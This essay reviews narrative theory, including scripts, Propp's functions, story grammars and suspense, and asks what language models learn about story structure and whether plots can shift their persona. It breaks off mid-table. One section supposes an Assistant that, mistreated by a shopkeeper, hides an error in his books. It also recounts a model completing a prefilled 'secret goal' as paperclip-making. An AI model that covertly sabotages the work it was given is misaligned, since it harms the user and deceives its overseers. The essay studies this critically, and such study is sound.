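# What language models know about story structure, and whether it can change the character they play

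## Scripts, schemas, story grammars and the claim about personas

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers train such models on very large collections of writing, much of it stories such as novels, folktales, film summaries and anecdotes on web forums. A model that predicts this material well has presumably learned something about how stories are structured. This raises the questions of how much it has learned, and whether a model that recognises a familiar plot in its own conversation with a user starts to play the role that the plot gives it. Both questions draw on ideas about narrative that folklorists, psychologists and early AI researchers developed between the 1920s and the 1980s.

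### How a base model becomes an assistant

Training has two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The training procedure then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If the text so far is "The waiter brought the" and the next word is "bill", a model that gave "bill" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), while one that gave it 0.01 incurs 4.6. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, to reduce the average penalty. The result is a base model, which has no particular role in a conversation. Given half a recipe or half a ghost story, it will write the other half.

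To continue a story well, a model needs some representation of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, illustrates this with a passage that a base model completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, but she doesn't know that he has been seeking the same job for months. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To finish the passage sensibly, a model has to distinguish what Linda wants, what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. A model's personas are the characters it can represent and speak as.

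Developers can get a crude assistant out of a base model by formatting alone. They lay out the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", perhaps after a few sample conversations (one early team used fourteen), and let the model write the Assistant's next turn. In the second phase, post-training, they train the model on demonstrations, preferences or rewards to make helpful and accurate replies in the Assistant's turns more probable. Marks and colleagues argue that this refines one of the many personas the base model could already produce, so that a user talks to "something roughly like a character in an LLM-generated story" (LLM stands for large language model). They don't claim the idea is new, and they are unsure how complete it is, since a model might have aims that don't belong to any character. The claim about stories and personas depends on this account being at least roughly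 right.

### Schemas and scripts

Frederic Bartlett, a British psychologist, asked people to reproduce stories and pictures from memory and studied their errors. Brewer and Nakamura (1984) recount in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* that many of the errors made the material more regular, meaningful and conventional. Bartlett concluded that people actively fit new material to what they already know, which he called "effort after meaning". He called this existing knowledge a schema, and in 1932 defined it as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". On Brewer and Nakamura's reading, Bartlett's schemas are unconscious and generic. The mind abstracts them from many instances and can use them in new cases, much as a good tennis player returns a ball that arrives in a new place.

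Bartlett's official theory, that people rebuild every memory from the schema alone, went too far. It explains why a visitor to an office may later remember books that weren't there, but not how anyone could remember that the typewriter was an Underwood. When he discussed his data, he accepted that some unusual details survive alongside the schema, and nearly all later theorists have followed this second version.

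Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, in their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, made the idea precise enough for a computer program. Texts leave most things out, and they wanted to solve the practical problem of how readers fill them in. Their answer was the script, a schema for a familiar sequence of events. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, adapted Schank and Abelson's best-known example, the restaurant script.

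| Part of the script | Content |
|---|---|
| Roles | Customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner |
| Props | Tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip |
| Entry conditions | The customer is hungry and has money |
| Scene 1: entering | The customer comes in, looks for a table, chooses a seat, walks over and sits down |
| Scene 2: ordering | The customer picks up the menu, reads it, decides and signals; the waitress comes, takes the order and passes it to the cook; the cook prepares the food |
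| Scene 3: eating | The cook hands over the food, the waitress brings it, the customer eats |
| Scene 4: exiting | The waitress writes the bill and brings it; the customer tips her, pays the cashier and leaves |
| Results | The customer has less money and is no longer hungry; the owner has more money |

When a text mentions a restaurant or includes a few lines that match the script, the reader recalls the whole script. The reader then fills its slots with details from the text and fills the rest with typical values. If John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves, a reader infers that he ate the lasagna and that somebody brought a bill. If John turns up afterwards with tomato stains on his shirt, the reader can guess that they came from the lasagna.

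### What the memory experiments found

Bower and colleagues ran seven experiments, mostly with Stanford undergraduates, to test whether people have such structures. In the first, they gave each of 161 students one everyday situation and asked for about twenty typical actions in order. Agreement was high, and only four of the 730 actions in the restaurant lists appeared on just one student's list. A second group of thirty students marked where ten script-based texts fell into parts, with no hint about how many parts to look for. They put the breaks in the same places, so a script seems to consist of scenes made up of smaller actions.

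The memory tests used stories of about eight lines, each built from some of a script's actions. When students had read one story from a script, 19% of the actions they recalled were implied by the script but never stated in the story, and this rose to 31% when they had read two. In a recognition test, 45 students rated sentences from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). Sentences they had read averaged 5.46, unstated script actions 3.91, and false statements 1.71. The average for unstated actions rose to 4.81 when students had read two further stories from the same script.

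Some of this confusion occurred between stories whose actions were different but played the same role. For example, a nurse who takes a patient's blood pressure and a dental hygienist who x-rays teeth both perform the preliminaries before the doctor or dentist comes in. For pairs like that, the average rating of the unstated action was 2.73 when students had read one story from the script and 4.73 when they had read two or three. Bower and colleagues had not balanced their materials for this comparison, so the numbers should be treated with some caution. If the finding is right, people store scripts in a form more abstract than the wording, and a trope needs that kind of abstraction too.

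Scripts also affected memory for order. Twelve students studied lists of actions in which a few had been moved out of their usual place, then tried to rebuild each list from shuffled cards. They returned actions to the exact position they had seen 50% of the time when that position was the usual one, but only 18% of the time when the action had been displaced. They placed the displaced actions about halfway between where they had seen them and their usual place in the script.

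The experiment closest to next-word prediction gave the weakest result. Readers took 2.60 seconds to read a sentence when the line before it was the preceding step in the script, 2.73 seconds when it was two steps earlier, and 2.68 seconds when it was three steps earlier. People seem to expect the next step a little more than later ones, but reading time showed no clear trend beyond that.

### Propp's functions and the story grammars

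A script covers an errand, but the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp had already proposed a sequence for whole tales in his *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928). He identified 31 plot actions, such as the hero leaving home or the villain being defeated, that occur in a fixed order in Russian folktales. He called these actions functions and defined them by what they do for the plot, so a dragon and a stepmother can commit the same villainy.

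Propp's scheme was mechanical enough to program. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) describes a forgotten system that the linguist Joseph Grimes built around 1960. It drew a random subset of the 31 functions, put them in Propp's order and filled in templates to produce simple English or Spanish prose. A purely random draw could include the villain's defeat but leave out the villainy, because an ordering alone doesn't capture why one event requires another.

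Story grammars tried to supply the missing connections. Rumelhart (1975), in *Notes on a schema for stories*, presented a simple grammar, used it to uncover the structure of simple stories and added some first rules for summarising them. Jean Mandler and Nancy Johnson followed in 1977 with a grammar that they tied to what people recall. The model was the grammar of sentences. A sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, each of which breaks down further, and a story consists of a setting and an episode, which break down further too. A toy version, much smaller than either of the published grammars, needs three rules:

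- Story → Setting + Episode
- Episode → Initiating event + Reaction + Outcome
- Reaction → Goal + Attempt

Here is a four-sentence story to parse. *Mara kept six goats on a hillside. One night a storm blew the gate open and the goats got out. She wanted them back before morning, so she climbed the hill and rang the feeding bell. All six came down to her.*

```
Story
  Setting: Mara kept six goats on a hillside
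  Episode
    Initiating event: a storm blew the gate open, the goats got out
    Reaction
      Goal: she wanted them back before morning
      Attempt: she climbed the hill and rang the bell
    Outcome: all six came down
```

The first sentence is the setting because it describes a standing state of affairs. The second reports a change that gives Mara a reason to act. The third contains both a goal and an attempt, so the grammar's units are propositions, which needn't match sentences. The last tells whether she got what she wanted. If only five goats had come down, the missing one could have started a new episode, and the published grammars allow episodes inside episodes. The tree also suggests that a summary keeps the upper branches and drops the detail, which here leaves only that Mara's goats escaped and she got them back.

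### The objection, and the reply

John Black, who had also worked on the script experiments, and Robert Wilensky soon criticized the grammars on formal and semantic grounds in *An evaluation of story grammars* (Black and Wilensky, 1979). They argued for an approach based on what stories are about. Their main objection was that a story grammar should admit all stories and exclude everything else, and these grammars did neither. They gave examples of narratives that broke the rules but still struck them as stories, and of narratives that followed the rules but didn't strike them as stories.

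A text can fit a story grammar without being a story, and a story can depart from the order a grammar expects. Brewer (1982) points out in *Plan Understanding, Narrative Comprehension, and Story Schemas* that theories in this tradition would count a description of someone tying a shoe as a story. The toy grammar above has the same problem. Suppose Ann was in the kitchen, her lace came undone, she wanted it tied, she bent down to tie it, and it held. This fills every slot, but nobody would call it a story. A murder mystery is a story, but it starts after the murder and holds back a crucial fact until nearly the end. Brewer and Lichtenstein (1982) observe in *Stories Are to Entertain* that if ease of comprehension were the test of good order, we would have to call mysteries as a class badly organised.

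Mandler and Johnson replied in 1980. According to Brewer and Lichtenstein, they objected to the particular examples and said they sought only to describe folktales from the oral tradition, not to capture everybody's intuitions about what counts as a story. A harsher reply from other researchers, *A Re‐Evaluation of Story Grammars* (1981), charges Black and Wilensky with a false statement about formal language theory, doubtful analogies with English grammar, and several non sequiturs about how grammars generate non-stories.

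Some of those charges may well be right, but they concern the critics' formal argument, and the shoelace example still isn't a story. Mandler and Johnson's own reply is sensible, but it is also a retreat, since a grammar that fits a collection of folktales no longer explains what makes something a story in general. Wilensky went on to propose a theory of "story points" in *Story grammars versus story points* (1983), which explains what makes something a story by the content that gives it its point.

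### Why a script is not a plot

Nothing goes wrong in the shoelace example. Bower and colleagues discovered by accident that this matters. When they first asked students for an ordinary, boring story about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, the students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures. Bower and colleagues had to change the instructions before anyone would write a plain script. They admit that a script on its own is "miserably dull".

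In their last experiment, twenty-four students read six longer script-based texts into which the experimenters had inserted interruptions (such as an unreadable French menu, a wrong order or a spilled bowl of soup) and irrelevant remarks. The students treated the interruptions as the point of the story, recalling 53% of them after about ten minutes, compared with 38% of the routine actions and 32% of the irrelevant remarks.

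Brewer and Lichtenstein turned this intuition into a theory and reinterpreted much of the evidence for story grammars. They showed people videotapes of an actor doing a mundane task, such as setting up a slide projector, and tested what the viewers remembered. Viewers recalled goal-directed actions better than other actions and higher-level steps better than minor ones, and they shifted out-of-order steps back towards their normal place. Psychologists had found the same patterns in memory for stories and attributed them to story structure. But setting up a projector isn't a story, so the findings mostly show that people understand plans. Brewer and Lichtenstein argue that their effect on the reader distinguishes stories from other narratives. In their theory, stories are narratives whose main purpose is to entertain, and they do so by arranging events to produce suspense, surprise or curiosity.

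Brewer and Lichtenstein had tested this in 1981 with a story called "The Trip Home". Sam Levine, a district attorney fighting the Mob, gets into his car to drive home. A man across the street presses a button that starts a ten-minute timer on a bomb in the car. Levine takes a shortcut, stops to pull a rock out of a wheel, gets home and walks indoors, and then the car blows up. Other readers got the same drive without the bomb, or one of four other versions. The mean ratings below come from the University of Alberta's summary page, *Brewer & Lichtenstein (1981)* (2007).

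| Version | Liking | "Is it a story?" |
|---|---|---|
| No bomb, Sam drives home | 2.15 | 2.45 |
| Suspense, as told above | 4.85 | 5.05 |
| Suspense with added foreshadowing | 4.30 | 4.45 |
| Outcome told on the first page | 3.65 | 4.50 |
| Last page missing | 3.85 | 2.75 |
| Bomb revealed only after the explosion | 4.30 | 4.30 |

Adding the bomb roughly doubled readers' ratings of the text as a story. Removing the ending undid nearly all of that increase, though readers still liked the unfinished version a good deal more than the plain drive home. This suggests that a plot needs both a threat and an outcome to that threat. The evidence comes from only one story, written for the purpose, but the differences are large.

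Several AI researchers of the time held that a story is about a character who struggles to reach a difficult goal. Levine has no such struggle, as far as he knows; he has a rock in his wheel. Brewer describes a similar case, in which a driver heads home without difficulty while the reader knows that the gas line is leaking. Readers count such a text as a story, so the reader must see something go wrong, even if the character doesn't.

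Script knowledge and plot knowledge are different things for a language model to learn. Script knowledge lets it predict that the bill will probably come after dessert, while plot knowledge lets it predict that the man in the Cadillac will probably matter later in the story.

### The trope account and what it requires

A trope is a recurring device, character type or plot move that audiences recognise from other stories, such as the loyal servant whom a cruel master finally drives to revenge. The trope account is the claim that a model continues a conversation as a story of the recognised kind would go, including changes in its own character. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an Assistant to keep his books. Over fifty messages he praises its loyalty, blames it for his own mistakes, boasts of taking the credit for its work and announces that he will replace it on Friday. Nobody has mentioned fiction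 or asked for a role-play. In a novel, a steward treated like this would be planning revenge, and on the trope account the model becomes more likely to continue the conversation that way. The replies turn cold, and eventually the Assistant hides an error in the books. That would be a persona shift, a change in the character the model speaks as, caused by the plot. Writers on AI have given the idea a more formal version. Its best-known offshoot is the Waluigi argument, in which well-behaved characters flip into their opposites.

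The account given by Marks and colleagues allows for such a shift but doesn't imply it. They hold that post-training selects and refines a character, but not that the character has to follow a plot. They do report one clear case of a model borrowing from fiction. They wrote the start of a reply for Claude Opus 4, in which it resolved to be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and left the model to fill in the goal. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a common goal of machines in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal, but the opening they supplied strongly suggested a villain. The case gives some evidence about where a model gets a villain's traits, but little about whether routine work such as bookkeeping could turn it into one.

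For the trope account to hold, four things have to be true of a model:

1. It can predict typical continuations, both the routine ones of a script and the less routine ones of a plot.
2. It can tell which pattern a text follows.
3. It can keep track of that pattern over a long text.
4. It applies the pattern to its own turns as the Assistant, beyond text marked as fiction.

The second requirement is harder to meet than it looks, as script theorists found earlier. Bower and colleagues note that a visit to a cardiologist is also a visit to a doctor, a visit to a health professional, and a case of going somewhere to talk to someone, so it is unclear which script the reader uses. The most telling detail may also arrive late, forcing the reader to discard the first script and reinterpret everything. The shopkeeper's conversation is similarly ambiguous. It could be the start of a servant's revenge,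 a bad week at work, or another bookkeeping session in which the helper stays polite to the end. The trope account yields no specific prediction until we know which of these the model has settled on, and at what point in the fifty messages.

The fourth requirement also has a counterpart in the older work. Bower and colleagues remark that when actors eat in a restaurant on stage, most of the script still applies, but nobody expects the food to be hot or a real kitchen to lie behind the scenery. People know which parts of a pattern to cancel when the setting is pretend. A model would have to do something like the reverse and apply a pattern it learned largely from fiction to a conversation that isn't fiction. Post-training works against this because it makes further help a more probable continuation of the Assistant's turns than it was in the base model. So a model could fully meet the first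 three requirements, and correctly name the servant's revenge if asked, but still fail the fourth and go on keeping the shopkeeper's books.

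## Stories in the training data

A model can only learn how stories go from the text its developers give it, so it would help to know how much of that text is narrative. Nobody has a good figure, and Liu and colleagues knew of no study that had measured it. The nearest count comes from Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), who wanted to help developers choose better training data. In *Organize the Web*, they took a cleaned sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained small classifiers to sort every page by topic and format. The sample held 200 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

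Creative writing made up 1.9% of the sample by format, and personal blogs made up 22.9%. Literature, which need not be fiction, made up 4.9% by topic. The classifiers give each page a single format, so a post about a disastrous holiday counts as a blog post even if it tells a complete story, and the 1.9% is a low estimate for narrative. That share still comes to 3.8 billion tokens, or about 29,000 novels at 130,000 tokens each, and developers now train on trillions of tokens.

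The share of creative writing also depends on filters that don't target fiction. Wettig and colleagues found that a filter for educational value cut creative writing to 1.3%. Another filter, which favours text resembling a reference set made mostly of GPT-4 conversations, raised it to 5.4%.

### Scoring passages for narrative

In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) studied DOLMA, an open corpus of more than 3 trillion tokens. They left out code, mathematics and scientific papers. The remaining mix is about 63% web pages, 21% news, 5% Reddit and 5% Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. The rest is encyclopedic text.

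One approach is to score narrativity, the degree to which a text has the properties of a story, separately on eleven dimensions.

| Element | Dimension | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Focalization | A character's perspective filters the events |
| Agency | Emotion | Feelings are central |
| Agency | Cognition | Thoughts, reasons and wishes are central |
| Agency | Change of state | Somebody's condition changes |
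| Agency | Conflict | People struggle with each other, themselves or the world |
| Setting | Concreteness | The text describes things one could point at |
| Setting | Temporal grounding | The reader knows when this happens |
| Setting | Spatial grounding | The reader knows where this happens |
| Setting | Sensory detail | Sights, sounds, smells or textures are central |
| Events | Temporal order | One event clearly comes before the next |
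| Events | Causal relation | One event causes the next or makes it possible |

Raters score the first nine from 1 to 5. For the last two, they judge pairs of neighbouring events, and the passage's score is the share of pairs with the link in question. A separate program computes the twelfth measure, events per token. In one example, the narrator walks into a job interview, notices that the panel is twice the expected size, starts shaking and gets through the first question. The passage scores high on agency and events but low on setting, because nothing identifies the room or the year.

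Nobody can rate millions of passages by hand, so Johnson and colleagues worked in three steps. First, one of them rated 400 three-sentence passages, and two other people rated some of the same passages as a check. The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), averaged 0.75 on agency and 0.69 on setting. Next, the team compared three language models with the human ratings on half of the passages, found an average alpha of 0.71, and chose Google's Gemma to label 25,000 more. Finally, they trained two small classifiers, called NarraBERT, to imitate Gemma's labels and tested them on the other 200 human-rated passages. Alpha for agency and setting averaged 0.68, with a typical error of 0.57 points on the five-point scale.

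The classifiers thus agree with the main rater nearly as well as other people do, which is good enough for comparing large groups of documents. Some dimensions are less reliable than others, with an alpha of 0.78 for focalization but only 0.62 for change of state and 0.52 for sensory detail.

A bigger limitation for studying plot is that the passages are so short. Three sentences can contain a threat but rarely its outcome as well, and the readers of the car-bomb story needed both before they would call it a story. Johnson and colleagues measured the ingredients of narrative but did not count plots, tropes or endings.

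### Where the narrative text is

Johnson and colleagues ran the classifiers on about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents. Agency scores cluster near the bottom of the scale, so most of this text contains little about what anyone thinks or feels. Setting scores are more spread out because dates and place names appear in many kinds of text.

Reddit and Project Gutenberg score high on focalization and conflict and lower on temporal grounding, while Wikipedia has the opposite profile. Among formats, creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections all score high on focalization. Tutorials score high on concreteness and low on nearly everything else. Pages about crime and law are full of conflict but are seldom written from anyone's point of view. As one extreme example, Johnson and colleagues print a court report from Norwich in which a doorman describes a woman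 demanding to know who had her handbag and then punching somebody in the face. The report includes a place, a date, a quarrel and a clear order of events, but no one's thoughts. A model can evidently learn a good deal about how quarrels unfold from nonfiction.

The dimensions don't all rise and fall together, either. Focalization, emotion and cognition are strongly correlated with one another (0.75 on average), as are concreteness and sensory detail (0.76). But the first group has a weak negative correlation with grounding in time and place (−0.23). A developer who wanted "more narrative" would have to decide which dimensions to increase.

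Johnson and colleagues expect that adding more Reddit would show the model plenty of inner life but too little setting and event structure. It would also be imprecise, because documents from one source differ so much in how narrative they are. The researchers measured the spread of scores within each category, on a scale where 0 means that every document has the same score and 1 is the spread of the whole sample. The spread averaged 0.96 within a source, 0.92 within a topic and 0.89 within a format. Wikipedia is fairly uniform at 0.68, but creative writing, at 1.01, and Reddit, at 1.09, are more varied than the sample as a whole. The categories that a developer would most naturally add are the least uniform, so Johnson and colleagues recommend filtering inside them.

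Johnson and colleagues took three quarters of their sample from passages that an earlier classifier had marked as probably narrative, because they wanted plenty of narrative to study. Their comparisons between sources are still informative, but their totals don't show what fraction of the full DOLMA corpus is narrative.

### Elias in the lighthouse

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) starts with the stories that models write. Hamilton and Mimno gave four models five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", a thousand times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, and the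 word lighthouse. More than half of the stories had a lighthouse. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The models differ more than the headline figure suggests. Gemini favours Elias, GPT favours Mara and OLMo favours Elara, while Claude hardly uses any of the three names. Their stories mainly share the lighthouse and its keeper. The requests were very vague, so the result describes what these models write by default. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but they leave those out of the study.

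To find where the words came from, they compared the generated stories with 2,700 contemporary novels and with OLMo 3's public training data. The table gives rates per million words for five of the eleven words. The second column covers only OLMo's stories, so it is the fairest comparison with OLMo's training data.

| Word | All generated stories | OLMo's stories | Published novels | Fiction in pre-training web data | Stories in post-training data |
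|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 85 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 714 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Published fiction and web text can't explain why OLMo uses words like "Elara" and "lighthouse" so often in its stories. The post-training data comes closer, at least for names, but OLMo still writes "Elara" about 60 times as often as the name appears in its post-training stories, and "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often.

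Hamilton and Mimno then split the 78,958 post-training stories by stage. Of the 68,674 stories in demonstrations, which the model learns to imitate, 3.0% contained one of the eleven words, compared with 8.0% of the 6,876 in preference data and 10.9% of the 3,408 used in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno accordingly point to preference data in the abstract, but they are more careful in the main text. That care is justified, because more than two thirds of the roughly 3,000 stories with these words are in the demonstrations. They conclude that how often the words appear in the training data cannot explain the pattern, and they leave the cause open.

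### Why a small set of preferences can outweigh a large corpus

Preference data consists of requests, each with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. OLMo 3's developers train on such pairs with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair it computes a margin m and a penalty:

```
m = [log p(chosen) − log p0(chosen)] − [log p(rejected) − log p0(rejected)]
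penalty = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−βm)) )
```

Here p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, p0 is the probability it gave before this stage began, and β is a constant the developers set. At the start p equals p0, so m is 0 and the penalty is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and m grows to 10, the penalty falls to 0.31, and it keeps falling as m increases.

If 4 words in a million are "Elias", a model minimizes its pre-training penalty by giving "Elias" a probability of 4 in a million on average. The preference penalty depends only on how the two answers differ, so it sets no such target. Training on it can therefore strengthen anything that tends to separate chosen answers from rejected ones, even an incidental name or setting, well beyond its frequency in the data.

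*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further training the model to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, another company's model, made it worse. The same material became useful again when the developers paired it with even poorer answers and trained the model on the contrast. The text of Qwen's answers was the same in both cases, so counting words would not have revealed the difference.

Reinforcement learning can also amplify a habit. The model writes answers, an automatic check or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Suppose a model sets 5% of its stories in a lighthouse, and these score slightly better than the rest, so that each round of training doubles the odds of a lighthouse. After five rounds, 63% of its stories have one. These numbers are invented, but real training can compound a small preference in the same way. Post-training examples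 also have the same format as a chat in which somebody types "Write a story", with a user's request followed by a reply, whereas a novel in the pre-training data doesn't begin with a request.

These mechanisms show how a few thousand stories could have such a large effect, but nobody has shown that they produced Elias. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about games and cartoons or contain adult material, and about three quarters derive from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Hamilton and Mimno guess that post-training teaches a model to avoid other people's characters and anything obscene, which would make a lonely lighthouse keeper a safe choice. That seems plausible to me, but it doesn't explain why the setting would be a lighthouse rather than, say, a bakery.

 

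Hamilton and Mimno's count also covers only the chosen stories in the preference pairs. If lighthouses are just as common in the rejected stories, the pairs don't train the model to favor lighthouses.

OLMo 3 would allow a direct test, because its developers released copies of the model from before post-training and after each stage of it. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these copies to trace the effects of each stage, but to answer a different question. Hamilton and Mimno sampled only one finished OLMo model. Asking each copy for a thousand stories would show at which stage the lighthouse starts appearing in them.

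### Exposure and learning

Counts of training text show what a model could have learned from, but not what it learned, and Johnson and colleagues say they have shown no causal link between narrative in the data and a model's behaviour. How often a kind of story appears in training can be a poor guide to how often the model writes it. Lighthouse stories make up fewer than one in a million of the documents in OLMo 3's training, yet they dominate what it writes. Fan fiction and adult stories are common in its post-training data, but it seldom writes adult stories.

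What a model writes unprompted is also a poor guide to what it knows. A model that never writes about a cartoon character unprompted may write a good story about one on request. Post-training can narrow the range of a model's fiction, as *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reports, without erasing what the base model knew about other kinds of story. The same applies to the plot of the servant's revenge. Neither study counts how often that plot occurs in training data, and even an exact count wouldn't show whether a model could recognise it or would apply it to its own conversation. Stronger evidence would come from training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of data, which Johnson and colleagues propose for narrative and other researchers have tried with text about AI.

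For most widely used models, it isn't publicly known which stories were in the training data. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's training mix in 2020 but has released no specifics for newer models. Liu and colleagues write that outsiders can't tell whether a given text was in the pre-training data of proprietary models, or of most models with public weights. Hamilton and Mimno could trace the words for only one of their four models. They think it likely that all current models have used similar preference data, but had no way to check this for Claude, Gemini or GPT.

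## Tests of everyday scripts and story endings

The oldest direct tests of what models have learned about stories concern scripts. A researcher deletes an event from a news story, or the last sentence from a short tale, and checks whether a program can supply it. These tests address the first requirement of the trope account, that a model can predict typical continuations, but they mostly cover the routine continuations that a script provides.

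### Predicting a missing event

Early AI researchers wrote their scripts by hand. In *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* (2008), Chambers and Jurafsky tried to have a program learn similar knowledge from newspapers. Their program follows one character through an article and records each verb along with the character's grammatical role. In one example, a football player called McCann throws two interceptions, somebody pulls him aside and tells him he will start, and he completes his first two passes. The chain is threw (subject), pulled (object), told (object), start (subject), completed (subject). The roles matter because when one person pushes another, the person who was pushed is the one who falls.

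For the test, which they called the narrative cloze, they removed one event from a chain and had the program rank every candidate for the gap. The ranking uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two events share a character than they would by chance:

```
PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]
score of a candidate = sum of its PMI with each known event
```

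If two events are unrelated, P(a, b) equals P(a) × P(b) and the PMI is 0. Suppose we have 1,000 stories, each about one person. In 20 of them a court convicts the person, and in 30 the person pleads guilty or not guilty. The table scores three candidates for a third event, using invented counts and natural logarithms. (Chambers and Jurafsky counted pairs of events, not stories, but the principle is the same.)

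| Candidate | Stories with it | Shared with "convicted" | PMI | Shared with "pleaded" | PMI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentenced (object) | 25 | 10 | 3.00 | 9 | 2.48 | 5.48 |
| said (subject) | 500 | 12 | 0.18 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| yodelled (subject) | 1 | 1 | 3.91 | 1 | 3.51 | 7.42 |

"Said" appears in more stories with the known events than "sentenced" does, but its score is close to zero because half of all the stories contain it. "Yodelled" gets the highest score because of a single story in which a defendant yodelled. Chambers and Jurafsky lowered the scores of rare events to limit this problem.

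Chambers and Jurafsky trained the program on about a million news articles. For a person who pleaded, admitted something and was convicted, its top suggestions were "sentenced", "paroled" and "fired". They then tested it on 740 gaps from 69 articles, with around 9,000 candidate verbs for each gap. When the program ignored grammatical roles, the right verb had an average rank of 1,160. A simpler program, which counted verbs in the same article regardless of who was involved, averaged 1,826. Following one character clearly helps, though the right verb still ranked below about a thousand wrong ones on average. Chambers and Jurafsky meant the test only for comparing programs and didn't claim that people could solve it.

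The PMI of two events is the same whichever comes first, so a program could do well at this without any information about whether an arrest comes before a trial. Chambers and Jurafsky tested order separately. They trained a classifier to predict from clues such as tense whether one event came before another, ran it over the news articles and counted its predictions for each pair of events. They then used the counts to score the true order of events in a test article against random orders of the same events. The true order scored higher 75% of the time, and 89% of the time in articles with at least ten ordered pairs.

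### Why common events inflate the scores

Other researchers adopted the narrative cloze but automated it. In *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test*, Chambers (2017), one of the test's inventors, criticized the automated versions for keeping repeated events and noted that forms of "said" make up 20% of the data. In one chain he printed, five of the ten events are "said", so a model that always answers "said" gets half of the gaps right. The original test counted each event once, so the same model would get one in six right.

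Chambers measured how often several methods put the right event among their top 50 guesses. Always listing the most common events succeeded 33.8% of the time, and a model that used neighbouring events succeeded 46.5% of the time. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) succeeded only 3.8% of the time, but this rose to 39.1% once he removed rare events from its candidates. Earlier papers had disagreed about whether PMI worked, and he traces nearly all of this disagreement to event frequency. For a chain that included scoring and heading, listing common events gave "said", "have" and "had", while PMI gave "scored", "beat" and "played", which are clearly about a match.

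Weber, Rudinger and Van Durme (2020), in *Causal Inference of Script Knowledge*, found an even larger effect in a collection of novels. They trained a small language model on sequences of events and counted how often the right event was among its top 100 guesses. It scored 65.3% on all the gaps, but only 1.7% when they excluded gaps whose answer was one of the 200 most common events. PMI's score rose from 1.8% to 4.9%. Both methods predicted informative events poorly, but the usual score showed this only for PMI.

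This is a flaw in the scoring, and it doesn't show that language models can't learn scripts. Pichotta and Mooney (2016), in *Using Sentence-Level LSTM Language Models for Script Inference*, trained some networks on plain Wikipedia sentences and others on events that a program had extracted from the same sentences. The plain-text networks predicted the next sentence's events about as well as the others, so extracting events first, as Chambers and Jurafsky had, made little difference.

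### Events that share a cause

Even informative pairs of events can be misleading. Weber and colleagues give the example of people eating popcorn and crying at a sad film. These events will occur together in stories, although the popcorn doesn't cause the crying. A measure based on how often one event follows another can't distinguish this pattern from a causal link.

Their solution was to ask what would happen if someone inserted an event into a story and left everything before it unchanged:

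```
p(next | do(event)) = average over contexts of p(next | event, context)
```

For example, suppose people cry in 30% of scenes that follow a sad film and 1% of other scenes, whether or not there is popcorn. Suppose 10% of all scenes follow a sad film, but 80% of scenes with popcorn do. People then cry in 24% of the scenes that already contain popcorn. If we add popcorn to every scene, they cry in 3.9% of them, the same as before we added it.

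Weber and colleagues estimated these averages from 2,000 passages, after annotators had marked earlier events that a passage implied but didn't mention. People then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely one event was to follow or result from another. Pairs chosen by the causal method averaged 49.7, compared with 36.0 for the language model and 34.9 for PMI. When the methods continued a chain of three events, the gap between the causal method and the language model was smaller, at 60.1 to 57.4, and could be due to chance.

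The same doubt applies to the servant's revenge. A model may have learned that cruelty leads to revenge, or only that cruel masters and vengeful servants appear in the same melodramas. If it has learned only the second, cruelty should have a weaker effect in a conversation about bookkeeping, which has few other signs of melodrama.

### Choosing, ordering and writing the steps

Large pre-trained models let researchers test script knowledge more directly. In *Probing Script Knowledge from Pre-Trained Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested BERT, a 2018 model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text. They used 60 everyday activities, such as cleaning laundry, and divided script knowledge into three tasks.

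| Task | What BERT had to judge | Score before further training | Score after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
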